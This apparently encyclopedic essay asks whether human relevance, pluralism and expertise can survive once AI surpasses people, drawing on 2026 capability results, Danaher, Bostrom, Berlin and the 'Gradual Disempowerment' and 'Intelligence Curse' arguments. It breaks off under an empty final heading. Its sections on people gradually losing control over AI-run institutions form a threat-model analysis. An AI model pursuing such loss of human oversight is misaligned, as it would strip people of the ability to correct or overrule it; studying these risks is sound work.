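# Whether human relevance, pluralism and expertise can be preserved once AI exceeds human capability

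## What it means for AI to exceed human capability

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of engineering that builds machines to do work that otherwise requires human thought. For most of its history, machines beat people at a few narrow jobs and people did the rest. If machines come to do nearly everything better and more cheaply, societies could lose human relevance, pluralism and expertise. Human relevance means that what people do, want or decide significantly affects how society runs. Pluralism is the lasting coexistence of different values, ways of life and independent centres of power. Expertise is the skill, acquired through effort, to do a task or to judge whether someone has done it well. Researchers, AI companies and their critics disagree about whether anyone can preserve these things. Since a public dispute in autumn 2026 over handing authority to machines, they have also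 disagreed about whether anyone should try.

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "exceeds human capability", which different people use for very different thresholds.

### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly all the cognitive work a capable person can. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is more capable than large organisations of human experts across a very broad range of tasks. Both definitions follow *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind.

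One definition of AGI is a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. That standard is lower than it may sound. Current models already outperform people in many respects and fall short mainly in breadth, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks from the start.

The bar for superintelligence is far higher. It excludes systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each excels in a single domain. Genewein and colleagues describe a superintelligence as a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010, perhaps while working ten times faster. They limit the experts to 2010 tools because better tools make people more capable, and people with AI tools could match any superintelligence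 by first building one and then asking it for the answer.

The Legg-Hutter score is a formal counterpart to these informal bars. It averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle set. The score of an agent π is the sum over all tasks μ of 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), where V is the reward the agent can expect on the task and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks count for more. Nobody can compute the score exactly, but it is useful here as a concept because it places intelligence on a continuum, with no sharp line between AGI and what comes after it.

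The DeepMind report also considers a stricter definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system counts as superintelligent once it performs as well alone as it does with a large group of people. Genewein and colleagues decline to use it, partly because it could wrongly suggest that people are no longer needed. They argue that even when people can add no cognitive work, people must still direct the system towards results they find worthwhile. This is a fair point, but it leaves open whether people would keep jobs or authority as well as a say in what is worthwhile.

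### One task, most tasks, and most tasks for less money

A machine that beats people at one task seldom threatens a whole role. A calculator does sums faster than any accountant, and accountants spend their time on the rest of the job. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, gives the example of word processing, which in the 1960s required an enormous amount of labour from specialised workers, most of them women. Computers took over the task, and offices reorganised around other work.

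When machines do better at most tasks, displaced workers have fewer jobs to move into. But a machine that does a task better may not do it more cheaply, and employers compare the cost of an acceptable result. A human role is therefore at risk once a machine can produce that result for less. 4gravitons describes AGI in these terms, as a package of technology covering so many tasks that human intelligence stops being economically viable. The paper *What will remain for people to do*, published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, sets a higher threshold, at which machines perform all economically useful tasks more productively than people.

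An AI agent (a model that carries out a job step by step with little supervision) can be capable of a job and still cost more than a person. If each attempt costs c, checking the result costs v, and the attempt succeeds with probability p, an employer who retries after each failure pays an average of (c + v)/p for a good result, assuming the attempts are independent. When an attempt costs $20 and works half the time, a good result costs about $40 if an automatic check is nearly free. If each check takes $100 of an expert's time, a good result costs $240, and a person who charges $200 keeps the work. In practice a model often repeats its own mistakes, which raises the average cost.

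Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that AI researchers were running up charges of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents, more than most workers earn in a month. Such prices give people little protection, though, because Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year.

Institutions also take time to reorganise. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, regard advanced AI as transformative but expect the pace of social change to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by progress in capability. If they are right, people can keep a role after a machine could fill it for less money, though this leaves open how long they would keep it.

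### Where AI stands in December 2026

The clearest cases of AI exceeding the best human experts come from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture says, roughly, that a problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation is enough (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof*, 2026). As Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), this means that for a whole family of optimisation problems, it is NP-hard, and so considered intractable, to get even slightly closer to the best answer than one standard method does.

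Specialists had worked on the conjecture for years. When rumours of the AI proof spread in September, three of them hurried to publish a milestone result before it came out. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had long worked towards a proof, could not read OpenAI's paper without help from an AI model, and described its central construction as "alien craziness". The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet.

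Six weeks later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a smooth estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reckons this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

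Within a day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library had certified the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the checks. The library states the hypothesis correctly. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved is exactly the one stated. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof, and two of them have been mathematically proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false one.

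The Riemann hypothesis is true, but hardly anybody can say why. Romero (2026) recounts in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a version of the proof for human readers, but gave up on it as a "travesty of slop" after more than 250,000 pages. A person still had a large part in the discovery. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might combine, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

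In software, the usual measure is the "time horizon" devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines the 50% time horizon as the time a human needs for software tasks that the AI solves with 50% probability. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put it at about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The Opus 4.6 estimate was highly uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

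AI took on larger jobs during 2026. Genewein and colleagues cite the conversion of Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. In September, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (*Research acceleration*, 2026).

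AI's time horizons in everyday work are shorter than the headline figures suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's plot with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than the one OpenAI observed and 41 times longer than Google's. Real work is messier than a benchmark, and an 80% success rate is much harder to reach than 50%. For someone deciding whether to replace a colleague with AI, performance on real work at the higher success rate is what matters.

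### Tasks that a machine can check and tasks that it cannot

AI has advanced furthest in mathematics and coding partly because results in both can be checked automatically. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Proofs can be checked with a program called Lean, and software can be run against tests. Nobody has a comparable check for the choice of a research direction, which may take years to prove right or wrong.

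METR's latest evaluation supports the same conclusion. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update that added much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's suite. In one task, models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

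Checkability doesn't fully explain which tasks AI agents do well. The OpenAI figures that Udinmwen reported show that agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model), even though engineers can test inference code. People commonly call such uneven performance "jagged", and OpenAI's November follow-up to *Research acceleration* (2026) is subtitled "The jagged frontier".

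Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and that people who take comfort in this gap confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. According to Todd, verifiability is a matter of degree, the standard training methods still work when feedback is slow, and skill gained on checkable tasks carries over to others. Todd allows that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than the rest.

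METR's results are compatible with Todd's argument, because AI can score poorly in November 2026 and still be improving at the rate Todd claims. The forecast could easily be wrong by several years, but machines' present weakness at judgement is still a poor basis for a permanent human role. For now, that weakness does keep people involved. OpenAI says that people there still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system.

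### Vallor's objection to the word "superhuman"

The discussion so far has compared people and machines by the tasks they complete. The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to this comparison in the May 2024 essay *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*. Vallor criticizes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks", and OpenAI, whose charter defines AGI by performance at "most economically valuable work".

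Vallor argues that in ordinary usage "superhuman" means human, but more so. Superman qualifies because he loves, grieves and doubts as people do, only more intensely. Nobody calls a cheetah superhuman for outrunning people, or thinks superhumans arrived with Colossus, the British machine that broke codes faster than people could during the Second World War. An AI system, she holds, has no consciousness, feeling or moral intelligence, so calling it superhuman because it completes more tasks assumes that being human amounts to completing tasks. If readers accept that assumption, she writes, the conclusion that machines will surpass people is "almost mundane".

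*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) classifies definitions of AGI and finds that many are presented as purely technical but rely on unstated value judgments.

A good reply is that institutions do pay and promote people by the tasks they perform. A hospital that can have its scans read for a tenth of the price can stop hiring radiologists without adopting any theory of human nature. The economic sense of AGI describes that situation without claiming that machines are like people or superior to them. Vallor comes close to conceding this when she writes that industry has long pressed people to see themselves as interchangeable machines, to be discarded once a more productive one appears. She objects that this is a bad way to value people, but it can still determine who gets hired.

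The part of the objection that still holds is about human worth. If human value never depended on being the best at tasks, then AI outperforming people doesn't determine whether they should matter to how society runs. Vallor borrows the philosopher Albert Borgmann's example of cooking, which revived after the microwave oven arrived and which people now prize more than they did before. The example shows that people can still value an activity after a machine has made it unnecessary, though this is less reassuring for those who need to be paid for it.

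### Three questions

Here, "preservation" means any deliberate arrangement intended to maintain relevance, pluralism or expertise when machines would do better. The case for it depends on the answers to three questions.

- Is preservation worth having? If a machine would do the work better, or govern better, a defence of the human role has to appeal to something other than results.
- Does it need effort? People may go on wanting human company, human judgement and human rivals without any law to make them, in which case much of what matters would look after itself.
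- Can it last? A firm or a state that keeps people where machines would do better pays a price for it, and its rivals may decline to pay.

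## What human relevance, pluralism and expertise are

Whether preservation is worthwhile, and whether it can last, depends on what people want to preserve. A law that keeps surgeons employed, for example, does not help preserve a dying language, or give surgeons or the language's speakers more say over their government.

### Being needed, being heeded and being in charge

Human relevance covers three conditions that often go together today but that machines could separate.

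- People are *needed* if others lose something when they stop what they are doing.
- People are *heeded* if their wishes change what happens.
- People are *in charge* if they can overrule whoever, or whatever, makes the decisions.

How much others lose when someone stops working depends on what can replace that person's work. A town, for example, needs a nurse only to the extent that the nurse's work is worth more to it than the best substitute for the same money. A better machine makes the substitute more valuable, so the nurse can become less needed while working as well as ever.

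*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence without any AI seizing power, makes a distinction close to the one between being heeded and being needed. People have explicit means of control, such as voting and consumer choice. But institutions also tend to serve human interests because they can't function without human participation. A government that depends on its workers has a reason to keep them healthy even if it never asks them what they want.

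People can be in charge without doing the work themselves. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably. Control in this sense is always relative to who has it and at what level. A taxi passenger, for example, controls the destination and leaves the route to the driver. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone can put their goals out of reach.

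Once people delegate decisions, the narrower power to overrule them matters most. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of civilisational risk, notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the objectives, the rules or who holds authority. If they lose those means, their formal authority can outlast their real influence.

The same analysis separates influence from prosperity. It describes a future in which people remain numerous and rich but have permanently lost any meaningful say over where civilisation goes. It rates human agency at a given time from 0 to 1, and counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and cannot realistically regain it. A single number doesn't show how influence is divided among people, so a dictatorship could in principle score as well as a democracy.

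Relevance also differs from personal agency. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of AI assistants, defines agency as a person's capacity to wilfully shape their future by acting in their environment. A hermit who grows his own food has plenty of agency but almost no effect on how society runs.

Five familiar cases show how the conditions come apart.

| | Needed | Heeded | In charge | Well off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
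| Constitutional monarch | As a figurehead, and replaceable | A little | On paper | Yes |
| Pensioner | Rarely for paid work | As a voter and customer | Jointly, with other voters | Often |
| Rentier living on dividends | The capital is; the owner isn't | As a customer and shareholder | Over their own property | Yes |
| Well-kept pet | By its owner | On small matters | No | Yes |
| Volunteer whose work a machine could do | Only if no machine is available or people want a human | Somewhat, by the charity | Over their own time | Depends on other income |

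In Britain a bill becomes law only with royal assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks humanity could end up in a similar position. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said it would be very scary to be a "useless head of state" of a machine economy that people don't understand. He added that kings who once owned everything somehow became figureheads with little freedom to act.

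Duvenaud argues that Western states have treated people well because they needed them ("Life can only get so bad when you're needed"). Pensioners are a harder case for this argument, because many countries treat retired people well for decades after they stop working. But pensioners vote, and they live among workers who expect to retire. A society in which machines supported everyone would have no such workers, so the comfort of today's pensioners is weak evidence of how that society would treat people.

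Rentiers may be less safe than they seem. Their capital is still needed, but a factory runs just as well after its owner dies, and the owner's income depends on courts and police to enforce the claim. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI that replaces labour gives society less incentive to care about people while entrenching those who already hold power. Even that entrenchment may not last, and Duvenaud gives the example of the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. He concedes he has no "slam-dunk story" in which people fail to keep a small income from the machine economy forever.

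A pet can get a door opened by whining, and its owner would grieve if it died, so in a small way the owner both listens to it and needs it. But the pet can't overrule the owner's decision to take it to the vet, or bargain by threatening to withhold its company. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can withhold what others need.

Whether the volunteer is needed depends on the charity's circumstances. Suppose she packs food parcels. If the food bank has an idle packing machine, nobody goes hungry when she stays at home, but if it can't afford one, she is needed. She is also needed if she delivers the parcels and the recipients look forward to seeing her, because a machine would not be a full substitute.

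### Danaher on human obsolescence

The legal scholar John Danaher would welcome a world that no longer needs people's work. In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) declares human obsolescence "imminent". According to Pitts's review of the book, Danaher defines obsolescence as "being no longer useful or used" and distinguishes it from death or nonexistence. In Mason's interview *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?*, Danaher said that people would not become irrelevant to the future, but their activities would be less significant. He is predicting that people will be needed less, which doesn't settle whether they would still be listened to or in charge.

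Danaher's chapter *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) summarises his case against work, which he defines as activity done for an economic reward. He accepts that many people like their jobs, but objects to the system of employment. He argues that each person has good reason to take a job, but when everyone does, the result is bad for most workers: employers dominate them, their jobs are insecure, pay is unequal, and work takes over their time and thoughts. If people didn't need to earn and had a fair share of what machines produce, they could pursue whatever they thought worthwhile.

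Danaher then raises a problem for his own view. Machines good enough to end work would also take over scientific discovery and the relief of suffering, which people find meaningful even without pay. He also worries that automation turns people from moral agents, who act responsibly, into "moral patients", who passively receive benefits. Chan, in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, replies that this worry assumes people will largely give in to the temptation to over-rely on AI for motivation and decisions, and that Danaher needs to support that assumption.

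People could respond by merging with machines, which Danaher calls the cyborg utopia. He prefers a "virtual utopia", partly because cyborgs might remain useful enough to end up working again. There, people leave objective goods such as scientific progress to machines and spend their time on family, friends and games. He adapts the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of a game as a voluntary triumph over unnecessary obstacles, and adds that a game must serve no higher purpose. The skills and friendships people gain from games are still real. Nobody needs a blacksmith to make a sword by hand today, and a smith who no longer had to sell swords could devote herself entirely to the craft.

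Cea, Lueje Seeger and Wachter (2023) criticize Danaher's virtual utopia in *Technological Unemployment and Meaning in Life*, drawing on *buen vivir* ("good living"), a philosophy with roots in Latin American indigenous cultures. They argue that the virtual utopia would make human relationships needlessly dependent on technology, cut people off further from nature and add to environmental damage. Pitts objects that Danaher doesn't explain how to stop the owners of virtual worlds from exploiting the people in them.

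Pitts's objection is the more serious one for human relevance. Danaher can answer part of the critique from *buen vivir*, since his games could include activities without headsets, such as carpentry or hill walking. But he assumes that everyone gets a fair share of the wealth. People who have withdrawn from economic life would have to secure that share without the bargaining power that comes from being needed, and nothing in the virtual utopia ensures that others would keep listening to them.

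### Bostrom on losing the point of effort

Danaher's players still have to practise if they want to improve. In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) considers a "post-instrumental" world, where even that is unnecessary because human effort has no practical use. Hammerton (2024), in a review of the book, explains that Bostrom distinguishes this "deep redundancy" from "shallow redundancy", the loss of jobs. People could deal with shallow redundancy by developing a culture that teaches them to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. Deep redundancy removes the point of any effort, including effort spent on oneself. Nobody would need to exercise if tiny robots could condition the body during sleep, or to study if an AI could edit knowledge into the brain.

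Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* goes through several answers Bostrom offers to deep redundancy, for people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as a real purpose. People who only want to avoid artificially induced bliss can appreciate art or enjoy tea. Those who want a risk of failure can climb Everest without a helicopter. If someone needs to make a difference to others, a friend can pledge to be sad unless that person reaches the summit. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* describes a similar idea, the "gift of purpose", in which a friend requires you, personally, to do something. People with the strictest standards are left with religious rituals and promises to the dead, which a machine can't carry out for them.

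Bostrom also questions whether a meaningful life has to be useful. As Hammerton explains it, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that meaning requires an orientation towards the good that produces value in the world, but people in deep utopia could not produce any. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate the good around them, and asks why that isn't enough.

Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't defend his theory of meaning against its rivals or say how to weigh lost meaning against added pleasure. Without such an account, nobody can tell whether the compensations are worth it. Astral Codex Ten doubts that even sport would survive. If a computer could predict from your genes and training exactly how much you will lift in two years, a weightlifting contest would have little suspense. People still play chess and Go even though machines outplay them, but they don't know in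 advance which person will win.

The review also mentions politics, a source of meaning that Bostrom barely discusses. People in utopia would still have to decide, for example, whether to allow zones where no machine will rescue a climber who falls. Those who took part in that decision would have something to do that wasn't a game, and they would be in charge of something even if nobody needed their labour.

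### Pluralism of values, cultures and powers

Politics would survive abundance only if people still disagreed about ends. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin begins *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969) with this point. Where people agree on ends, he writes, only questions about means remain, and "experts or machines" can settle them. He thought people would never reach such agreement, because real goods conflict.

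Berlin held that there are many genuine values, and that they can clash even when everyone understands them correctly. Mercy can conflict with justice, and liberty with equality. People who choose one lose some of the other, and a cleverer plan can't always prevent the loss. Berlin contrasted this view with what he called monism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, monism holds that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together.

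He added that values are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures them and no general rule ranks them. Scholars dispute how far he meant this to go. On a moderate reading, people can still reason their way to a decision in a particular case, and a machine might do this better than a person in hard cases. On a radical reading, people can't compare values at all and simply have to pick, so there is no correct answer for a machine to find.

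Berlin thought people could understand the values of other cultures, and that some values are valid for all human beings. He distinguished this pluralism from relativism, which treats values as a matter of taste. His example of relativism is someone who likes white coffee and can't understand a preference for black. The philosopher John Gray accepts Berlin's pluralism but argues that it undermines liberalism, because if no value always comes first, pluralism can hardly require every society to put liberty first. George Crowder and William Galston have tried to reconcile the two. Berlin himself saw an affinity between them, and he placed great weight on people's freedom to choose because they must choose between ultimate ends.

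Berlin's claim is about values, and it would be true even in a monastery where everyone shared one faith and obeyed one abbot, because the abbot would still have to choose between mercy and justice. Cultural diversity is a fact about how people live. The Ottoman Empire had it for centuries, with Christian and Jewish communities running many of their own affairs under one sultan. Power is dispersed when no person or body can overrule everyone else. Medieval Iceland had no king, and a few dozen chieftains shared power over people who had one language and one law. Power can also be dispersed among monists, as it was during the Cold War, when two rival blocs each included many people who were sure that theirs was the one right way to organise society.

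Evidence about one kind of pluralism is therefore little help in judging the others. A company could train an AI model to present dozens of moral traditions fairly and still decide alone what the model tells a billion users.

### Doing, judging and understanding

Expertise also has three parts, and a person can have one without another. Doing is the ability to carry out a task. Judging is the ability to tell whether someone or something has done it well. Understanding is the ability to explain why a method works and to foresee where it will fail. Most cyclists cannot explain how they balance. A football coach can judge a free kick he could no longer take, and a historian may understand how shipwrights built wooden hulls without ever having built one.

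Finding a proof, checking it and understanding it can happen separately. Claude did much of the work of finding the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and other programs checked it, but hardly any mathematician understands why the result holds.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the word "enfeeblement" for the gradual loss of the knowledge needed to maintain civilisation, which would leave people as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) argues that people are at greater risk of losing the skills they use to find out what matters to them, put it into words, commit to it and coordinate around it. If that is right, the loss would damage relevance directly, because control, as Chin and colleagues use the term, includes setting goals as well as achieving them. People who had lost these skills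 might no longer know what to ask for, even if they got everything they asked for.

Losing a skill doesn't always make people less powerful. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, counts deskilling as disempowerment only if the lost skill is integral to seeing a situation accurately, sensing what one values or acting on those values. Forgetting how to do long division matters little while calculators are around, but someone who can no longer tell a fair loan from a ruinous one depends on whoever advises them.

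### How the three support and obstruct one another

People need expertise for the power to overrule an AI to be worth having. A minister who can veto an AI's plan for flood defences, but can't tell a good plan from a bad one, can only approve everything or veto at random. Chin and colleagues similarly say that control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; the minister can intervene but can't sense the problem.

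Experts in turn need power to be dispersed. An engineer who finds a flaw in the plan has good reason to keep quiet if her only possible employer owns the machine. She is freer to speak if she can go to a rival firm, a university or a newspaper. The essay *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* notes a possible decline in unions, churches and the local press, which stand between the citizen and the state and give people a common voice.

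Being needed also helps protect pluralism, because workers who can strike don't have to persuade the government that their way of life is admirable. Duvenaud told Wiblin that if everyone lived on a basic income from the state, each group would have to argue that it deserved the money more than the others, and officials would end up deciding which ways of life to subsidise. He acknowledged that this might not happen if people could get the total increased, since one group could then gain without another losing.

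These goods also conflict with one another. Suppose a law says that only licensed doctors may diagnose illness, however accurate machines become. Doctors are still needed and keep using their skills, but they also have a reason to limit entry to the profession, charge more and resist evidence that a machine or a nurse does better. The law gives them bargaining power partly at patients' expense. It can also reduce pluralism if the licensing body recognises one school of medicine and excludes its rivals.

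Dispersed power can leave nobody in charge. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* observes that every country in an arms race can end up in a position that none of them wanted. A central authority might be able to stop the race, but countries would have to give up some of the independence that pluralism is supposed to protect.

### Means and ends

People can value human relevance, pluralism and expertise for their effects or for their own sake. In Berlin's account, John Stuart Mill defends liberty in both ways. Mill argues that without liberty the truth will not come to light and civilisation will not advance. He also holds that leaving a person only one option, however good, denies that he has a life of his own to live.

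An argument for preserving human skill because of its results can fail as AI improves. If people should keep diagnostic skill because doctors catch the machine's mistakes, the case weakens as the mistakes become rarer, and fails once human checking adds more errors than it removes. An argument that treats skill as good in itself avoids this problem but may justify much less. Danaher values craft for its own sake and is content for people to practise it in games, where nothing depends on the outcome. Anyone who wants human doctors to keep a say in the treatment of real patients has to show either that patients do better as a result, or that the doctors' say is valuable enough in itself to justify worse outcomes for patients.

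## Why preserving them is said to need deliberate effort

Earlier societies didn't have to decide whether to keep people relevant, because governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, employers needed workers, and only people could fill those roles. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI will remove this need, and that people will slowly lose influence as institutions come to rely on AI instead. If they are right, people will lose their relevance unless they deliberately work to keep it.

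### The argument step by step

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Large institutions today mostly produce what people want.
2. They do so partly because they can't run without people.
3. AI will become a better substitute for people in nearly every role.
4. Institutions that replace people will outcompete those that don't.
5. When people lose influence in one part of society, they lose it more easily in the others.
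6. People eventually have too little influence left to reverse the process.

Kulveit and colleagues support the first claim with figures from the American economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and the labour share, the part of a country's income paid for work, has stayed near 60% for over a century. People therefore do most of the buying and much of the producing, so the economy has to respond to them. Kulveit and colleagues call today's institutions only "fairly aligned" with human wishes, and do not claim that these institutions are just.

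The second claim covers several kinds of dependence on people. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Rulers also need police to follow orders, and officers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Cultural beliefs have also needed living people to pass them on, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to die out with them.

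A calculator only does an accountant's arithmetic, but an AI system could also decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over human roles in policing, law and entertainment too, and even in friendship, since a machine can offer unlimited patience and affection.

Employers would gain from replacing human workers with AI because copying a trained model takes only computing power, while training a surgeon takes years. Employers must also follow minimum-wage and safety rules for human staff that don't apply to software. Expecting this switch can speed it up. If students think machines will soon do all translation, fewer will train as translators, and publishers will have to use the machines.

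The fifth claim is that the links between the economy, government and public opinion can do harm as well as good. Government could restrain the economy, and public opinion could restrain government, but an industry can also use its money to influence both. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades influencing laws and attitudes to smoking this way.

In the milder of two possible outcomes, people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which by some measures are more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the states around them. In the worse outcome, machines outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues support these claims with mechanisms and historical analogies. They call the risk "substantial" but don't quantify it.

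### From wages to data centres

For example, a hypothetical state might raise $50 billion a year, $40 billion of it from taxes on wages and on what workers buy. Its legislature pays for universities partly because graduates earn more and so pay more tax.

AI companies then build data centres there, and local employers replace accountants, programmers and call-centre staff with AI. Taxes from workers fall to $15 billion, while taxes on the data centres and their owners rise to $45 billion. The treasury now collects $60 billion in total, so officials see no emergency.

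Suppose officials have a billion dollars to spend on either a university or power lines for another data centre. The university would once have brought in $1.2 billion in later taxes, but with few graduate jobs left it would bring in $300 million. The power lines would bring in $1.5 billion. Officials who decide on revenue alone would choose the power lines, even if they wish the students well.

A handful of companies now pay three-quarters of the budget, and they can threaten to build elsewhere. Laid-off residents can't strike, and they live on a payment from the state, which gives officials new power over them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden: redistribution protects people economically by making them depend on a government that now has less reason to listen to them. The companies can also pay for advertising and news coverage that make the arrangement seem natural.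 If the state later automates its police, it will no longer need officers willing to carry out unpopular orders.

The residents can still vote, so they could elect a legislature that divides the $60 billion among them and leaves them better off than before. The argument therefore also depends on the political claim that people who have only their votes will sooner or later fail to get their share.

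American politicians have begun to discuss where such revenue should come from. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in stock, that would start a public wealth fund. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax, and Virginia lawmakers have approved a measure that appears to be the first of its kind in the country. The paper recommends using such taxes to fund AI regulators, which would give them a steady income but also a reason to want the industry to grow.

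If the argument is right, timing matters. *Position* (2026) urges governments to pass "token taxes" on the use of AI models before losing the incentive to look after citizens. An early tax could still leave citizens dependent on the state, but they would at least have bargained for it while employers needed them.

### The intelligence curse and the petrostates

Some governments already get most of their income from sources other than their people's work, usually oil. Political scientists call them rentier states. They often suffer from the "resource curse", in which countries rich in natural resources grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) predict that AI will have a similar effect on every government and company that comes to rely on it.

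According to The Intelligence Curse, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can affect who stays in power, by voting or threatening revolt. AI that replaces labour removes the financial reason. Drago and Laine use this to answer the common reply that people will always want human teachers. They say parents may well want them, but nobody with money will have an incentive to fund the schools.

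Drago and Laine also suggest a way to tell whether the curse has begun. They would worry if ordinary governments came to rely on corporate taxes as heavily as some governments rely on natural resources. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By comparison, oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

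Norway and Congo show that this share is a poor guide on its own. The two countries depend on resources to a similar degree, yet Norway has a public fund worth over $300,000 per person, while nearly three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials and an active press when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not.

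Dictatorships also differ from one another. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. (*Position* is therefore wrong to list Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.) The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which they say led rulers in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to buy support with welfare.

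Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect anyone from an AI-powered dictatorship. A ruler who grants welfare out of fear can withdraw it once the fear passes, and AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless. They think democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse.

Norway's example is encouraging for people who live in established democracies, but it is a limited test. Most of the government's revenue doesn't come from oil, and Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so it has never had to decide how to treat citizens whose labour was worth nothing. Even oil states need people to run the wells, the army and the ministries, and their rulers know the oil may run out. AI could remove all these reasons to invest in people.

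AI also differs from oil in a more hopeful way, because AI companies have to compete with rivals who keep building better or cheaper models, while an oil field belongs to whoever controls the land. If competition drives prices down, much of the gain could go to the people who use AI rather than to a few owners. A government would then have less revenue from AI profits, though it would still have fewer wages to tax.

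### Sahoo on losing the capacity to object

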